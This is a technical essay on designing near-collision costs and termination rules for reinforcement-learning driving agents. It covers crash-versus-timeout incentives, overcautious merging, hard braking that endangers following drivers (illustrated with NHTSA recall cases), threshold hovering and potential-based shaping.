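Published driving rewards have the same problem. The roundabout reward that Knox and colleagues examined subtracts 0.1 per step for up to 500 steps, so a car that never moves loses 50, but a collision subtracts only 10 and ends the drive. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) sets the penalty at 10 for running out of time and 1 + v for a collision at v m/s. A car stuck in a queue therefore loses 4 if it hits the vehicle ahead at 3 m/s, but 10 if it waits for the time limit. Rewards for speed or distance can hide the problem while traffic is moving.

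One fix is to make the collision penalty larger than any total near-collision cost the car could avoid by crashing. With a cost of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.975, following closely forever has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40, so a penalty above 40 is enough.

Another option is to treat the crash as an *absorbing state*, which the car never leaves and where it keeps incurring a cost. If that cost is 1 per step, crashing at once has a total cost of 20 + 39 = 59, compared with 40 for following closely forever. Thomas and colleagues' penalty works this way, applying at every step after a violation.

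A time limit needs different treatment from a true ending because the drive would continue past it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the future value to zero at a true ending but keeps the estimated value when time runs out. Otherwise a car five steps from the limit would account for only five more steps of cost. Short limits can also make cars hurry. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports more collisions in scenes with distant goals, because cars squeezed past others to arrive within about nine seconds.

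*CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, lets the simulation continue after a violation so that the learner can practise recovering. It removes future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. The method needs future reward to be positive. If the car's expected future reward is 40, a 10% chance of losing it lowers the expected total by 4. If it is −40, the same chance raises the total by 4, which brings back termination bias.

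### Cars that will not merge

Even with the right termination rule, a car will avoid a safe manoeuvre if the manoeuvre's near-collision cost exceeds its reward. Suppose a car brakes gently at 3 m/s² and stops 2 m behind a queue. Its time to collision (TTC) stays below 1.5 s for about 1.9 s. With four steps per second and a cost of 1 for each step below that threshold, each stop costs about 8, so three ordinary stops cost more than a collision, which costs 20.

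Merging can be worse. A 5 m car that enters the middle of a 30 m gap has 12.5 m ahead and behind. At 15 m/s, Huang and colleagues' headway formula gives a cost of 0.31 per step for the front gap. If the designer also applies the cost to the rear gap, and the gaps take ten seconds to open up, the merge costs about 24 in total, so the car will stay on the slip road if the reward for merging is 20.

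In dense traffic, every car from the slip road merged without a crash in only 31% of test drives with Teng and colleagues' method, compared with 19% for the best rival method. Many of the remaining drives ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge. All the learning methods used the same cost, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the cost from that of the traffic or the time limit. The results still show why a low crash rate should be reported with a completion rate.

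Larger margins also reduce road capacity. With 5 m cars at 15 m/s, a lane carries about 2,350 vehicles an hour at a headway of 1.2 s, 1,540 at 2 s and 1,080 at 3 s. Larger margins have also reduced reward in experiments, as the widest hand-set margin did in He and colleagues' robot tasks.

A cautious style does not guarantee safety either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It over-reacted to vehicles cutting in during 81% of tests and was extremely conservative whenever it followed a vehicle at steady speed. Yet it crashed about a thousand times as often per mile as human drivers. Its large following gaps did not prevent collisions in 79% of tests where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and 71% of tests where an oncoming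 vehicle strayed into its lane.

Other drivers may also exploit caution. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared Waymo's and Lyft's cars at junctions without traffic lights. Lyft's cars needed harder braking when following human-driven vehicles, while Waymo's needed about as much as human drivers following each other. The paper suggests that people pushed Lyft's cars into yielding, and that excessive caution can provoke aggressive driving. Its evidence is vehicle movements, which don't establish what the drivers were thinking.

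Before training, a designer can check whether a cost function will encourage excess caution by adding up the costs it assigns to a careful human's drive. If an uneventful drive has a higher total cost than a crash, the near-collision costs are too large, apply too often or start too early.

### Braking that moves the risk behind

Suppose a car at 15 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag and stops. The driver 15 m behind takes 1.15 s to start braking, then brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the car at about 9 m/s. If the car had braked at 3 m/s², the follower could have stopped in time. A cost based only on the road ahead counts the hard stop as an improvement.

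The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several systems for unexpected braking. NHTSA (2022) opened an inquiry into the robotaxi company Cruise after three reports of a car braking hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind, who then hit it. NHTSA closed the inquiry after a recall (*Automated Driving System (ADS)*, 2024). Cruise attributed the braking partly to wrong predictions about vehicles following closely.

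NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar recall, in which Zoox, a robotaxi company, said its software may have "reacted over-cautiously". In one of the crashes, according to Zoox, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake.

Driver-assistance systems have the same problem. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers Tesla cars that slowed suddenly on clear roads, often when the sun cast shadows on them. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler trucks that braked with no apparent obstacle. FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* reports that in an official test, one of these trucks braked hard for a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. Daimler said the test did not represent real driving.

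| System | Vehicles | Braking events or reports | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1,194 | 7,632 events | 10, of which 4 caused injury |
| Zoox | 258 | Not stated | 4, of which 3 caused injury |
| Tesla | 695,000 | About 25,900 reports | None found |
| Daimler | About 250,000 | 347 reports | 24 reported |

The rows are not comparable because Cruise's figure includes every braking event above certain thresholds, justified or not, while the Tesla and Daimler figures come from complaints and company records. NHTSA doesn't say whether any of these systems used a near-collision cost. The cases show that overestimating danger causes harm, whichever part of the software makes the error.

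Much of the false braking also seems avoidable. Zoox and Cruise reduced it with software updates, and another supplier's emergency brakes on the same truck models had a much lower rate of claims. Tesla's typical slowdown was 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, which apparently left following drivers enough room.

Designers can fix the cost function by including the risk that braking creates behind the car. The planner then brakes hard for a child and gently, or not at all, for a bag. The rear term needs careful design, because penalizing the car when another vehicle approaches from behind can cause other problems.

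### Paying for someone else's mistake

Teng and colleagues apply a cost of 1/TTC for the nearest vehicle behind whenever it is getting closer. If a tailgater doing 20 m/s is 10 m behind a car doing 15 m/s, the car incurs a cost of 0.5 per step at a weight of 1. The car is not at fault, but it can end the cost by speeding up to 20 m/s. A vehicle that cuts in similarly creates a cost for the front gap, which the car can end fastest by braking.

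*AD4RL* (2024), a set of benchmarks for learning from recorded drives, penalises a short rear gap only while the car itself is changing lane. At other times, the gap depends on the driver behind, so this rule avoids penalising a car for being tailgated. However, this term also doesn't penalise a car for braking sharply in front of a close follower, and the penalty for a bad lane change stops as soon as the manoeuvre is complete.

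Teng and colleagues use a finer test of responsibility. For each possible action, a network predicts eight possible futures, and a second network estimates their costs. The risk of an action is the average cost of the worst two. The method then compares the action the car took with a "safe reference policy", which resembles the current policy but gives each action a weight of

current probability × exp(−risk).

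Responsibility is how much the chosen action's risk exceeds the reference policy's average risk, or zero if it doesn't. The table shows this calculation, using invented risk values, for a car that holds its speed when it could have braked.

| Situation | Risk if it brakes | Risk if it holds speed | How often the policy brakes | Responsibility for holding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1 | 3 | 50% | 1.8 |
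| After someone cuts in | 11 | 13 | 50% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary traffic, reckless policy | 1 | 3 | 1% | 0.14 |

The cut-in adds 10 to both risks and leaves responsibility unchanged, as the designer wants. The last row shows a weakness in the method. If a policy hardly ever brakes, its reference policy hardly ever does either, so the method assigns it little responsibility for the same dangerous choice.

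The predictions also extend only five steps ahead, so they may miss an earlier decision to drive beside a lorry that was likely to change lanes. Responsibility only determines how strongly training corrects each car, and the ordinary cost limit still includes charges that other drivers caused.

Assigning cost by blame always risks removing the car's reason to drive defensively. The exposure charge described earlier preserves that reason by penalizing the car for the expected harm when it enters a risky position, but it needs a good estimate of how often other people make mistakes. The Zoox crashes illustrate why blame alone is a poor guide. A motorcyclist who comes up fast from behind may share the fault, but gentler braking by the car could still have prevented the crash.

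### Hovering at the threshold

If the cost is zero beyond an 18 m gap and shorter gaps bring more progress, the best gap for the car may be exactly 18 m. Human drivers on the same road would keep a range of gaps, few of them near 18 m. The trained car stays at 18 m all the time, so a wet road or delayed braking can use up the safety margin on any drive.

A cost that rises gradually does not necessarily stop this. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot with an arm, explains that its soft constraints allow small violations whenever the extra reward exceeds the expected loss. A car trained the same way might end up driving slightly inside the threshold.

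Common safety statistics can miss this problem. A car that always keeps its time to collision (TTC) 0.1 s above a threshold gets a perfect score on the share of time spent below it, one of the measures Teng and colleagues report. They also report the average of the lowest TTC in each drive, which would be more revealing. A designer could also plot all the gaps and look for a cluster near the threshold.

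Varying the threshold at random between training drives, and leaving its value out of the policy's inputs, removes the fixed edge. If the threshold is drawn uniformly from 16 to 20 m, an 18 m gap incurs a cost in half the drives, and every extra metre up to 20 m lowers that share. The designer still has to choose the range from braking distances, because randomizing a badly placed threshold does not make it safer.

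### Charging twice for one danger

Adding measures covers more kinds of danger, but many measures respond to the same danger. Suppose a cost function adds 1 for a headway below 1.5 s, 1 for a TTC below 1.5 s and 1 for a required deceleration above 5 m/s². At 20 m from the stopped vehicle in the running example, all three conditions hold and the total cost is 3. At 2 m behind a car at equal speed, only the headway condition holds and the total cost is 1. The cost is three times as high in the first case largely because the function counts the same danger three times.

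Knox and colleagues give a related example of a reward that counts damage to the car twice because it penalises both collisions and repair costs. They recommend separating the overlapping part and counting it once. For measures of closeness, a designer can use the largest cost instead of the sum, as the lunar robot's training method does with its constraints. Both states above then have a cost of 1.

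Taking the maximum counts only the worst danger. If a cyclist is close ahead and a lorry is close alongside, moving away from the less dangerous of the two doesn't reduce the cost. A better compromise is to take the maximum over measures for each road user and then add the results across road users. The measures have to be put on a common scale first, or the one whose units give the largest numbers will always set the maximum.

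### When the computed danger is wrong

A cost is only as accurate as the positions and speeds used to compute it. False braking for shadows and steel plates comes from overestimating danger, but the software can also underestimate it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* describes Zoox cars that, above 40 mph, could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle emerging from a driveway and then be unable to avoid it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a stopped Zoox car that could move off after losing track of a person lying beside it. A cost based on distance to a person no longer applies once the software has lost track of them.

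Random errors in measured closing speed don't cancel out in the cost. Suppose a car follows another at the same speed, 15 m behind, and its sensor misreads the closing speed by 0.5 m/s in either direction. Half the readings show the gap closing and produce a 1/TTC cost of 0.033, while the other half show it opening and produce no cost. The average is positive even though the true cost is zero, so the car can lower its average cost by falling back.

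In a simulator, the designer can calculate the cost from the true positions while the policy receives only noisy sensor readings. The policy then learns how much extra room to leave for sensor error. A planner on a real road doesn't know the true positions, so it has to average the cost over the positions and speeds consistent with its sensor readings, including the possibility that it has failed to detect someone.

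### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Several of these failures arise because the designer adds the cost to help the learner, but it also changes which policy is best. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, the potential, and adds to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the present state and s′ the next one. To warn of danger, Φ can be the danger score with a minus sign. The car then loses reward as danger rises and gets it back as danger falls.

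In the next table, a car merges through a tight gap without touching anyone. Its danger score starts at 0, and there is no discounting.

| Step | Danger after the step | Ordinary cost | Shaping reward F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | 8 | 0 |

If merging earns a reward of 10 and waiting earns 5, the car should merge. An ordinary near-collision cost lowers the reward for merging to 2, so waiting scores higher. With shaping, merging still earns 10, but the learner gets a warning from the first step.

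The same cancellation works with discounting. Over a drive of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

Σ γᵗF = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

If the potential is zero at the end of every drive, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(first state). The car's actions don't affect the first state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't change their ranking. An ordinary near-collision cost can change the ranking because the amount it adds depends on the route the car takes through the dangerous states.

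The condition on the final state matters when a drive ends in a crash. If the danger score is 5 just before contact, the last shaping reward must be +5, which cancels the shaping penalties the car received on the way in. The collision cost alone then determines how heavily the crash is penalized, so shaping doesn't correct a collision cost that is too small.

The guarantee also covers only the best policy, so shaping may still change the behavior of a learner that stops short of it. Shaping a safety cost this way can also make it negative, which some constrained methods are not designed to handle. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the score with and without the shaping reward. They studied eight driving papers with shaped rewards in detail, and none discussed a guarantee of this kind.

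### Is closeness itself a harm?

A defender of near-collision costs can reply that the best policy ought to change. A car that passes a cyclist at arm's length frightens them even without touching them, and a car that pulls out too late forces someone else to brake. Knox and colleagues themselves include effects on cyclists, pedestrians and people in other cars among the outcomes a driving reward should measure, and warn that omitting an outcome amounts to indifference about it.

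This is a good argument for penalizing fright and forced braking, but most published near-collision costs measure neither. Passing close to an empty parked car frightens no one, so under this argument it should be penalized only for the risk of a collision. A fast, close pass on a parallel course may frighten a cyclist, but TTC is then infinite, so a TTC cost is zero. A cost for forced braking should measure the other driver's deceleration, which the United Nations regulation limits to 3 m/s² for lane changes, rather than the automated car's distance.

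The harm of a near-collision, such as fright, also needs its own price. If a designer values a bad fright at $1 and a passenger's time at $20 an hour, avoiding the fright justifies a delay of three minutes. Three minutes is a long delay for one overtaking manoeuvre, but $1 is tiny compared with the cost of a death. A designer who sets the charge for closeness high enough to prevent crashes can't justify it as the price of fright. Using one term to cover both fright and crashes would count the collision risk twice, since the collision cost already includes it.

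If fright counts as a harm when a car gets too close, it also counts when a car brakes for a shadow, so counting it does not always favour larger gaps. Tesla's sudden slowdowns alarmed drivers, although NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case partly because the demonstrated hazard was low. A designer can penalise both kinds of fright as real outcomes, and use potential-based shaping for any further penalty that exists only to help the car learn.
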